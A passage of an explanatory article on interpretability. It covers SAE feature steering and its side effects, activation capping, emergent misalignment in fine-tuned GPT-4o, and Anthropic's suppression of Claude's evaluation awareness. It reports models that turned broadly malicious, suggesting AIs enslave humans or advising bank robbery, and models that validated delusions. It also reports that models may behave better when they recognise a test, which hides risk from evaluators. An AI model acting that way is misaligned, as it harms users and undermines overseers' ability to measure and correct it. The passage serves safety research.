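A separate Microsoft study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), similarly reports that a model can appear to have forgotten specific information on standard tests but can still be made to recall it with varied questions and strategic prompts.

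### What a developer can promise

Suppose a model names a company's former chief executive as the current one. If the developer controls the prompt, putting the current name there is usually better than editing the weights. It leaves the weights unchanged, it did best at carrying a change through to related facts, and the developer can update the name when the next chief executive takes over. Editing the weights makes more sense when other people will run the model with their own prompts.

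A developer who does edit a fact should test the edit by having the model write full answers instead of comparing two probabilities. The tests should cover the original question, rephrasings of it, the reverse question ("Which company does she run?"), facts that follow from the change, and the chief executives of similar companies. After each new edit, the developer should rerun the tests for earlier edits.

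A request to remove someone's home address is harder, because a model that stops outputting the address may still contain it. Output filters and unlearning can both make the address harder to obtain, and that may be enough in practice if the model runs only on the company's own servers. If the company releases the weights, outsiders can examine them and remove any filter. The surest way to remove the address is to train a new model on data that never included it, but companies can rarely afford that for a single request. Without retraining, the company can accurately say that the model no longer outputs the address in its tests, but not that the address has been deleted.

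## Steering Claude 3 Sonnet to reduce social bias

In October 2024, Anthropic tested whether steering with SAE features could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Editing weights suits a fault that a developer can write down as one false sentence, but social bias is harder to specify because it is a tendency across many different answers.

The idea grew out of a demonstration a few months earlier, when Anthropic trained an SAE on the model and found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned this feature up, the model talked about the bridge. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), such examples raised the hope that features could be used to change a model's answers in specific, understandable ways. But this effect was easy to check, since anyone can see whether an answer mentions the bridge, and the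 researchers had looked only at examples, without measuring what else changed.

### A test of 29 features

For the new experiment, the researchers picked 29 features with labels related to social bias or political ideology. They steered with one feature at a time, at nine strengths, called steering factors, from −20 to 20. A negative factor pushes the activations away from the feature's direction.

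The researchers gave every steered version of the model the same four sets of multiple-choice questions. Two sets measured capability, MMLU in general knowledge and PubMedQA in biomedical research. The third, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), measures nine kinds of social bias, including age, gender and disability, with questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. The fourth set had questions about opinions on abortion and immigration, and the researchers counted how often the model took each side. Because they tested every feature on every set, they could see effects they had not been looking for.

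Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's capabilities. The researchers called this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that it was the same for all 29 features. Accuracy dropped sharply outside it, and strong steering could make the model unusable, so they studied bias only within the sweet spot. But a steady MMLU score shows only that the model can still answer exam questions, and all the unintended changes in bias described below happened within this range.

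### Intended and unintended effects

Steering some political features had the effect their labels suggested. The table shows how the share of answers on each side changed, in percentage points, as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
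| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |

In the first column, the neutrality feature moved anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral. In the second, the anti-abortion feature changed answers on immigration by 21.6 points, even though it does not seem to be active on text about immigration. The feature labelled for immigration, which an engineer would naturally choose to change these answers, changed them by only 3.9 points. Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated, which is plausible because people who hold one of these views often hold the other.

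Raising the steering factor of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. An engineer relying on the label might have turned the feature up to make the model more careful about gender. The researchers thought the steered model might be overemphasising gender. They also noted that an automated label can identify a feature's topic without showing whether amplifying the feature will make the model more or less biased.

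Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", gave the most encouraging results. Turning up either one tended to lower bias on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. Raising the second from 0 to 5 cut the bias score by 17% for age and 7% for disability, but by only about 3% overall. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, while the other feature did not. Accuracy may have dropped because BBQ lets the model answer that the text doesn't give enough information. A model that chooses this answer more often will look less biased on every topic, but it will also make mistakes when the text does give enough information.

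These figures are rough because the researchers estimated each probability from only 10 sampled answers per question, which made the results fluctuate visibly even around a steering factor of 0. They also examined 29 features and 11 kinds of social and political bias, or 319 combinations, so some of the most striking results may be partly due to chance. They acknowledged that multiple-choice questions capture little of how people use a model, and that 29 features are a tiny sample of the millions in the dictionary. They also steered the model while it processed the question, not just while it answered, which may have changed how it interpreted the question.

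### Why a feature's label doesn't predict its effect

Anthropic's main lesson was that the contexts that activate a feature need not match what the feature does when amplified. The structure of an SAE helps explain why. The label of feature $i$ describes the texts on which the encoder activates it, but steering adds only the decoder's vector $d_i$, which every later layer can respond to. Training encourages $d_i$ to help reconstruct activations on texts where the feature is active. Steering also adds it on texts where the feature is normally inactive, such as a BBQ question about an elderly man, and the label does not describe its effect there.

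Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this distinction into two measurements. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if the model converted it straight into logits. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the model becomes more likely to produce a token on the list:

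$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank among all the model's possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the number of possible next tokens. If steering raises the probability of "hair" from almost 0 to 0.8 and makes it the most likely next token, the output score is about 0.8.

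In Google's open Gemma 2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features in early layers mostly detected things in the input, while those in late layers mostly promoted words in the output.

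An engineer can therefore reject many useless features before trying to steer with them, by running the model once per feature. However, the output score measures only whether a feature promotes particular words. It would work well for a feature about the Golden Gate Bridge, but Anthropic could not have used it to predict that steering with a feature about gender would change how the model judged older people.

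### How steering compares with prompting

In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that writing instructions in the prompt was about as sensitive and specific as feature steering on the abortion and immigration questions. This weakens the case for steering, since prompting needs neither an SAE nor access to the model's activations. Three months later, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

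They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features at each of two layers in each model. Every method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then judged whether each answer contained the concept, addressed the instruction and read fluently, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

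An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that discussed a bridge but ignored the question would score 0. To give each method a fair chance, the researchers chose its best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested that strength on the other half.

The table shows average scores for Gemma-2-9B. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who later ran the same benchmark with their own steering set-up.

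| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Learned changes to activations (LoReFT) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
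| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting worked best by a wide margin, and steering with SAE features worked less well than steering with the difference between two averages. With every steering method, increasing the strength made answers less relevant to the instruction.

AxBench also supports Anthropic's lesson about labels, because it shows that a direction can reliably detect a concept and still be very poor at producing it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average steering score across both models fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes were among the best detectors, at 0.940, but scored only 0.098 for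 steering.

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had chosen its SAE features badly. After discarding features with low output scores, they got results two to three times the original ones, or slightly more at layer 31. The table shows that the filter accounts for only part of this gain. At layer 31, it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, and other differences in set-up must account for the rise from 0.140 to 0.387. Each AxBench concept also comes from one feature's label, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average and does not help a developer who needs that concept.

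In another reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed the problem to the feature labels. They matched SAE features to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, and a steering strength chosen separately for each feature, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA result but stayed below prompting. Removing the output score from their selection procedure made only a modest difference, which suggests that a well-labelled feature often affects the output as expected. However, popular topics such as baseball may be easier to steer towards than AxBench's often obscure concepts, and prompting did better on them too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics is still not the best method.

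Developers train these models to follow instructions, which is a reason to use prompting, although Jørgensen and Hansen note that it may make the comparison with steering seem unfair. They describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model and think it is less useful in production than in research, where it can show whether a feature has the effect its label describes. Steering still has some practical advantages, since a developer can vary its strength continuously and a user can't argue the model out of it, as they might with a system prompt.

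### Side effects in newer methods

Off-target effects have shrunk relative to the intended effect for only some methods, and prompting still causes fewer of them. The best evidence is from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models. It measured whether a concept appeared in the answers and also checked fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks.

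In their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, steering with a difference between averages, one of the older methods, raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.27, a loss of 0.84 for each point gained. Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 2. A newer method called A-PSR, which adjusts the strength of steering at each token and works on every layer, raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48, a loss of 0.37 per point. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, a loss of 0.12 per point.

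A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, which counts only concept, relevance and fluency. But Yang and colleagues found that no activation steering method produced more of the concept than prompting without also causing worse side effects, averaged over eleven kinds. The side effects also tended to be larger in other languages. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, 11 of 13 methods lowered relevance more than they had in English. When steering used the difference between averages, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. A developer who tests a steered model only in English could easily miss this.

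Unexpected side effects like the one Anthropic found with abortion and immigration are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards around 50 behaviours each, including thoroughness, initiative and detecting harmful intent, and measured the effect on a list of 67 behaviours. Each steered behaviour had about 22 to 33 reliable side effects, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects.

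An engineer can't reliably predict side effects from how far two directions overlap. The overlap is the same whichever direction the engineer steers, as in the earlier example with France, law and cooking, but side effects often aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with reliable effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. Raw similarity between directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

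Ong and colleagues could do better by estimating how the added vector changes on its way through the model. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learned a matrix $W$ that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. They also trained a probe $r_j$ at the later layer for each behaviour $j$. The forecast for steering along $v_i$ is then

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

A positive result means that steering towards behaviour $i$ should increase behaviour $j$. Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less accurate at predicting their size. An engineer could use these predictions to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

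### Removing or limiting a signal

All the steering described so far adds something to the activations, usually on every input. In 2024, Anthropic listed alternatives it had not tried, including removing a direction and steering only under certain conditions. Both have since given more encouraging results.

Removal worked well in a study of hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When prompts included realistic details such as a company's name and culture, models' interview rates differed by up to 12% across racial and gender groups. The researchers found directions correlated with race and gender and neutralised them while the models ran. This usually reduced the differences to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, while largely preserving the models' performance.

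The fault here is that the model uses a candidate's race or gender at all, so the right target is a direction that detects those attributes in the input. Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature responded to discussions of gender bias rather than to the gender of the person in the question. The hiring result may not carry over to biases that don't depend on such a clear piece of information.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) tested conditional steering on three small open models and found that it often worked about as well as ordinary steering while changing fewer other behaviours. But even the best methods for steering refusals consistently changed social behaviours too.

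In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied a conditional method to a model's whole persona. They had open models answer questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activation for full role-play from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, the assistant axis, that measures how much a model is acting as its usual self. Models tended to drift away from the assistant end in long emotional conversations, or when users pressed them about the models' consciousness, and they sometimes encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts.

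To prevent this drift, the researchers used activation capping. If $v$ is a unit vector along the axis and $\tau$ is a threshold, capping changes an activation $h$ to

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(v\cdot h - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 4. An activation with a readout of 6 along the axis is unchanged, because the minimum is 0. If the readout is 1, the minimum is −3, so capping adds $3v$ and raises the readout to 4. Ordinary steering with the same vector would add $3v$ in both cases, needlessly raising the first readout to 9.

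Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character fell by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit. Even so, the trade-off was much better than Anthropic had found with most of its 29 features. In a replayed conversation where Qwen's original response told a worried user that they were "touching the edges of something real", the capped model gave a hedged response instead.

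The best threshold for capping was the 25th percentile of readouts in a dataset made up mostly of role-play, which is roughly the assistant's average. Capping therefore probably also raises many ordinary activations that fall a little below that average. The researchers did not test capping on Claude or measure its effect on social bias, and they describe putting it into production as an open challenge.

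Its selectivity also depends on the user's language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured Qwen's default state in 31 languages. It was above the threshold set on English text only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the model even when it was behaving normally, and the change would generally be largest in languages with little text on the web. The axis also varied, with a cosine similarity to the English axis of 0.911 in Spanish but only 0.378 in Swahili. They suggest that developers may need a separate threshold for each language. They did not generate capped answers, so how much an English threshold would harm answers in Swahili is unknown.

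## Tracing misaligned answers in OpenAI's models to internal features

In the assistant-axis study, long conversations moved the models away from their usual persona, but each new conversation started from that persona again. Fine-tuning can shift a model's persona for every user. In 2025, OpenAI researchers investigated such a shift in their own models and developed two methods for finding the features behind it.

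### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also appeared in some of the fine-tuned models that Shone and Dunlap compared.

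When the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. An engineer would find this fault hard to trace, because searching the training data for the bad answers, such as those about enslaving humans, would turn up nothing.

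### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues first showed that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. One copy, trained on wrong advice about cars, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. To measure misalignment, they asked each copy 44 open-ended questions and used another model to count the answers that were malicious or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

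They then looked for the features responsible. They had trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any training as an assistant, and they applied it unchanged to every copy. The search had four steps:

1. They ran the model on the 44 questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
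2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
4. They steered the misaligned copies in the opposite direction to see whether the bad answers went away.

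The limit on incoherence matters because a model that produces gibberish can't give a malicious answer. In tests on Qwen3.5-27B, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the most misalignment at a moderate steering strength. At higher strengths the text became incoherent, and an engineer could mistake the drop in misaligned answers for a return to safe behaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect in GPT-4o had only the tenth-largest rise in activation. Six of the final ten features ranked below the top hundred, so a search limited to the features that changed most would have missed them.

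### The toxic persona feature

In web text, the strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Steering with this feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. When a prompt offered it one wish, its response was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

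The researchers propose that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious personas because they make such advice more likely. A persona that gives bad advice about cars would also give malicious answers about money. To test whether the toxic persona makes bad advice more likely, they added its direction to the original GPT-4o without training the model. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones, so fine-tuning on wrong advice can directly reduce the loss by strengthening this feature.

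The written reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, provides further evidence that doesn't depend on the SAE. When the researchers rewarded the model for giving bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

Across the datasets examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned copies of GPT-4o from aligned ones. The feature could also give an early warning, because it became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment questions. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

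Suppressing the feature was a less complete fix. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering away from it almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument", because steering strongly enough to change the behaviour sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short.

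The repair may have been incomplete partly because several features contribute. Six of the ten involved sarcasm, understatement or scathing criticism, and different features caused different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Each misaligned copy had its own mixture of faults, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature.

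### The assistant features that weakened

Wang and colleagues had ranked features by how much they rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 that fell most. Several were active on explanations, advice or the answers in question-and-answer text.

The feature whose activation fell furthest is the one most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Steering towards it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. Every other feature in this group that reduced misalignment made answers less coherent. Restoring the assistant persona therefore worked better than suppressing the toxic persona. An engineer who looked only at features that became more active would have missed it.

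Many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when the researchers suppressed them. OpenAI infers that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona and similar features drive it. If so, an engineer who ablates parts of a healthy model to find out what keeps it safe could easily miss a protective feature, because losing it may matter only when something else is pushing the model towards bad answers.

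### Repair by further training

The simplest repair was further fine-tuning, which didn't require using features. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score dropped to 0.1%, and a single ambiguous answer accounted for that remainder. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

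The model repaired with health advice was more likely than the other repaired model to keep writing insecure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level. Training on health advice may therefore have mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, without undoing the insecure coding the model had originally learned. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully recovered even after 180 training steps, about five times as many as the main score took to recover.

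A developer who knows that a recent batch of training data was bad should probably try this repair first, because it takes few resources and doesn't require identifying the right feature. The features are more useful when nobody knows that anything is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy in this respect, since they already knew the fault, had questions that reliably triggered it, and compared two models separated by one short fine-tuning run.

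They tested a partial way around this by ranking the features again using only the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top hundred. Someone reading the labels of those hundred features might have become suspicious, but two of the ten features that control misalignment weren't in the top thousand.

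### Ranking features by attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), who both worked on the first study, address two weaknesses of comparing models. The comparison requires a closely related model without the fault, and the features that differ most between the two models may not be the ones causing the fault. They expect the second problem to be worse after broad fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once. Their new method needs only the faulty model and some of its answers.

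Take a prompt and a bad answer that the model gave to it. Let $L$ be the loss on that answer, the negative logarithm of its probability, so that $L$ rises when the answer becomes less likely. Let $a$ be the middle-layer activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d$ a feature's direction, with length 1. Ablating the direction replaces its readout $a \cdot d$ with the average readout $\bar a \cdot d$ and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ alone:

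$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If $g = \nabla_a L$ is the gradient of the loss, the loss changes by approximately $g$ times the change in the activation:

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (a_{\text{new}} - a) = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

Suppose $g \cdot d = -0.4$ and $(a - \bar a)\cdot d = 3$. Ablating the feature would then raise the loss by an estimated $-(-0.4)(3) = 1.2$. If the estimate is right, the answer's probability would fall to $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%, of its original value. One backward pass supplies $g$, so the researchers can score all roughly 2 million features without running the model again for each.

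The first factor, the gradient $g \cdot d$, shows whether strengthening the feature would make the answer more likely. The second shows whether the feature is unusually active on this prompt. A high score requires both, so Dupré la Tour and Mossing treat attribution as an estimate of what did cause an answer, whereas the gradient alone finds what could cause it. For the same reason, they recommend using answers the model itself produced.

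Many features with high scores will be unrelated to the fault. For example, a feature for money helps the model give both honest and criminal answers to a question about money. The researchers therefore collect a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and subtract one attribution from the other. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, and only the gradients differ. The table shows three made-up features.

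| Feature | $(a-\bar a)\cdot d$ | $g\cdot d$, bad answer | $g\cdot d$, good answer | Attribution, bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | 3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5 |
| Money | 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| Film villains | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The film villain feature has by far the largest gradient for the bad answer, and steering with it might well produce such answers. But it is no more active than usual on this prompt, so none of the bad answer is attributed to it. The researchers average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers, then rank the features.

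### When the estimate fails

The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the readout moves from its current value to the average. Suppose the bad answer has probability $\text{sigmoid}(r)$, where $r$ is the feature's readout, so the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-r})$. At $r = 6$ the answer is almost certain, and the gradient is only −0.0025. If the average readout is 0, attribution predicts that ablation would raise the loss by 0.015. The true rise is 0.69, enough to halve the answer's probability. Attribution can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a feature that makes an answer almost certain.

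Integrated gradients would correct most of this error. Dupré la Tour and Mossing mention this and other refinements but used the simple formula. They then tested the highest-ranked features by steering. Steering can identify features that attribution ranked too high, but it can't find those ranked too low to be tested.

They also simplified the SAE by using the readout $a \cdot d$ instead of the strength its encoder would compute. If directions overlap, as in the earlier example with France, law and cooking, an active neighbouring concept can change a feature's readout. The formula also uses only the prompt's tokens, so it would miss a feature that becomes active only after the model starts writing its answer.

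### Two faults and one provocative feature

The first case study used a model that had developed emergent misalignment after training on inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many had directions close to those of words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". The researchers then steered the misaligned model away from each feature and steered a separate, aligned model towards it. GPT-5 graded the answers.

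The second model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a fault similar to the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update in April 2025. For this model, the researchers used 148 pairs of answers. In both cases, they compared the 100 features chosen by attribution with the 100 whose activation differed most between the faulty and the aligned model. More of the features chosen by attribution could shift the behaviour, in either direction, and their average shift was larger.

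The same feature came first in both attribution rankings and had the strongest effect in both steering tests, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In web text, it is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and its direction is close to those of words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "utterly". Answers steered towards it were aggressive and incendiary, so Dupré la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

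The researchers were surprised that two such different faults shared a feature. This may be because the feature makes any answer more extreme. A reply to a question about power could then fantasise about violence, and a reply to someone with a mistaken belief could agree with it wholeheartedly. If so, an engineer might be able to reduce both faults with one change. But that change could also weaken a forceful speech that a user had legitimately asked for, and the researchers don't report testing for such side effects.

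The result also makes diagnosis harder. Engineers who investigated only the validation problem might have labelled this feature "flattery", much as testing only texts about France would have suggested a France neuron in the earlier example.

### What could cause the fault and what did

Steering an aligned model shows that a feature can produce a fault, but the feature that produces it most strongly may not be the original cause. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first OpenAI method on four open models. Steering an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B with a single jailbreak feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice never produced more than 35% in any of the models. The strength of the feature's effect under steering therefore can't measure how much it contributed during fine-tuning.

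Vetter and colleagues found that the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not consistently repair it across models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. They also found no correlation between how much a feature's activation had changed and how well the feature steered the model.

However, the features' labels were informative. The researchers had picked about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and about a fifth of these could induce it. In the three models where they ran a comparison, these features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for random features whose activations had also changed a lot.

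When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some copies gave misaligned answers, often along with incoherent ones. The toxic persona feature, which can make GPT-4o misaligned, was not very active in these copies, so their misalignment probably had a different cause.

Suppressing a feature in the faulty model is better evidence, because it shows that the current behaviour depends on that feature. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, a 2025 replication on Llama and Qwen, ablated ten features in one layer and found that misalignment fell considerably but not to zero. In Llama, training on *good* advice also raised the activation of these features by a surprising amount, so part of the rise in the faulty model was unrelated to the fault.

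Researchers have to intervene during the training that produced a fault to find out whether a feature helped create it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They selected 20 features that could both induce and repair misalignment, then fine-tuned the original model on wrong financial advice while penalizing any movement of these features in the harmful direction. Misalignment fell from 40% to 2.8% at a high penalty, but 12% of answers became incoherent. When they also froze the later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence hardly rose.

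The models still learned to give bad financial advice, so the penalty had mostly stopped that training from affecting their answers on other topics. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for six other kinds of bad training data. The penalty worked less well on features chosen only because they had changed the most, which supports testing features by steering before acting on them.

But the misalignment gradually came back when training continued for more passes over the data. It returned even with the later layers frozen, and disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's. So the harmful signal still passed through that layer, probably along directions that the 20 features didn't cover. A new search found more features there that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. The first 20 features contributed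 to the misalignment, but training could produce it without them.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning and extracted several directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. This is strong evidence that the misalignment depends on something the model already had.

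The same intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have worked partly by preventing the model from learning from its training data. That would be a serious drawback for a developer whose data is mostly useful. Three different edits to the model's weights after training failed to remove its disposition towards misalignment.

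## Suppressing Claude's awareness of being tested

OpenAI's researchers knew their models were misaligned before they looked for the cause, but a company about to release a new model has to find out whether it misbehaves at all. It usually does this by placing the model in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. If the model recognises such a situation as a test, it may behave better than it would with real users, and the company will underestimate the risk. According to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found in 2025 that reasoning about being evaluated made a model take fewer covert actions.

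Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is verbalised if the model writes that it may be in a test, and unverbalised if the only signs are in its activations. Anthropic's auditors have tried to suppress this awareness by steering, to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

### Building the directions

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, describes an early audit of this kind. The auditors trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared each feature's average activation between an early snapshot and the final model.

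On tests of misalignment, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose the most on two of the four sets of tests. For one of these sets, the auditors measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise could not simply reflect suspicions the model wrote in its answers. A feature for mystical, often harmful AI personas fell, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment had also genuinely improved.

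The auditors assembled 14 directions to suppress. Four were features that had risen during training, including "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". They found six more by less systematic methods, such as looking for features that were active when the model wrote about being tested. The other four were contrast vectors, each built from two prompts that differ in one respect. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". If $a(p)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $p$, the contrast vector and the intervention are

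$$v = a(p_{\text{fictional}}) - a(p_{\text{real}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h - \alpha v$$

The auditors applied this at every token. They tuned the strength $\alpha$ by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the text, and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed them

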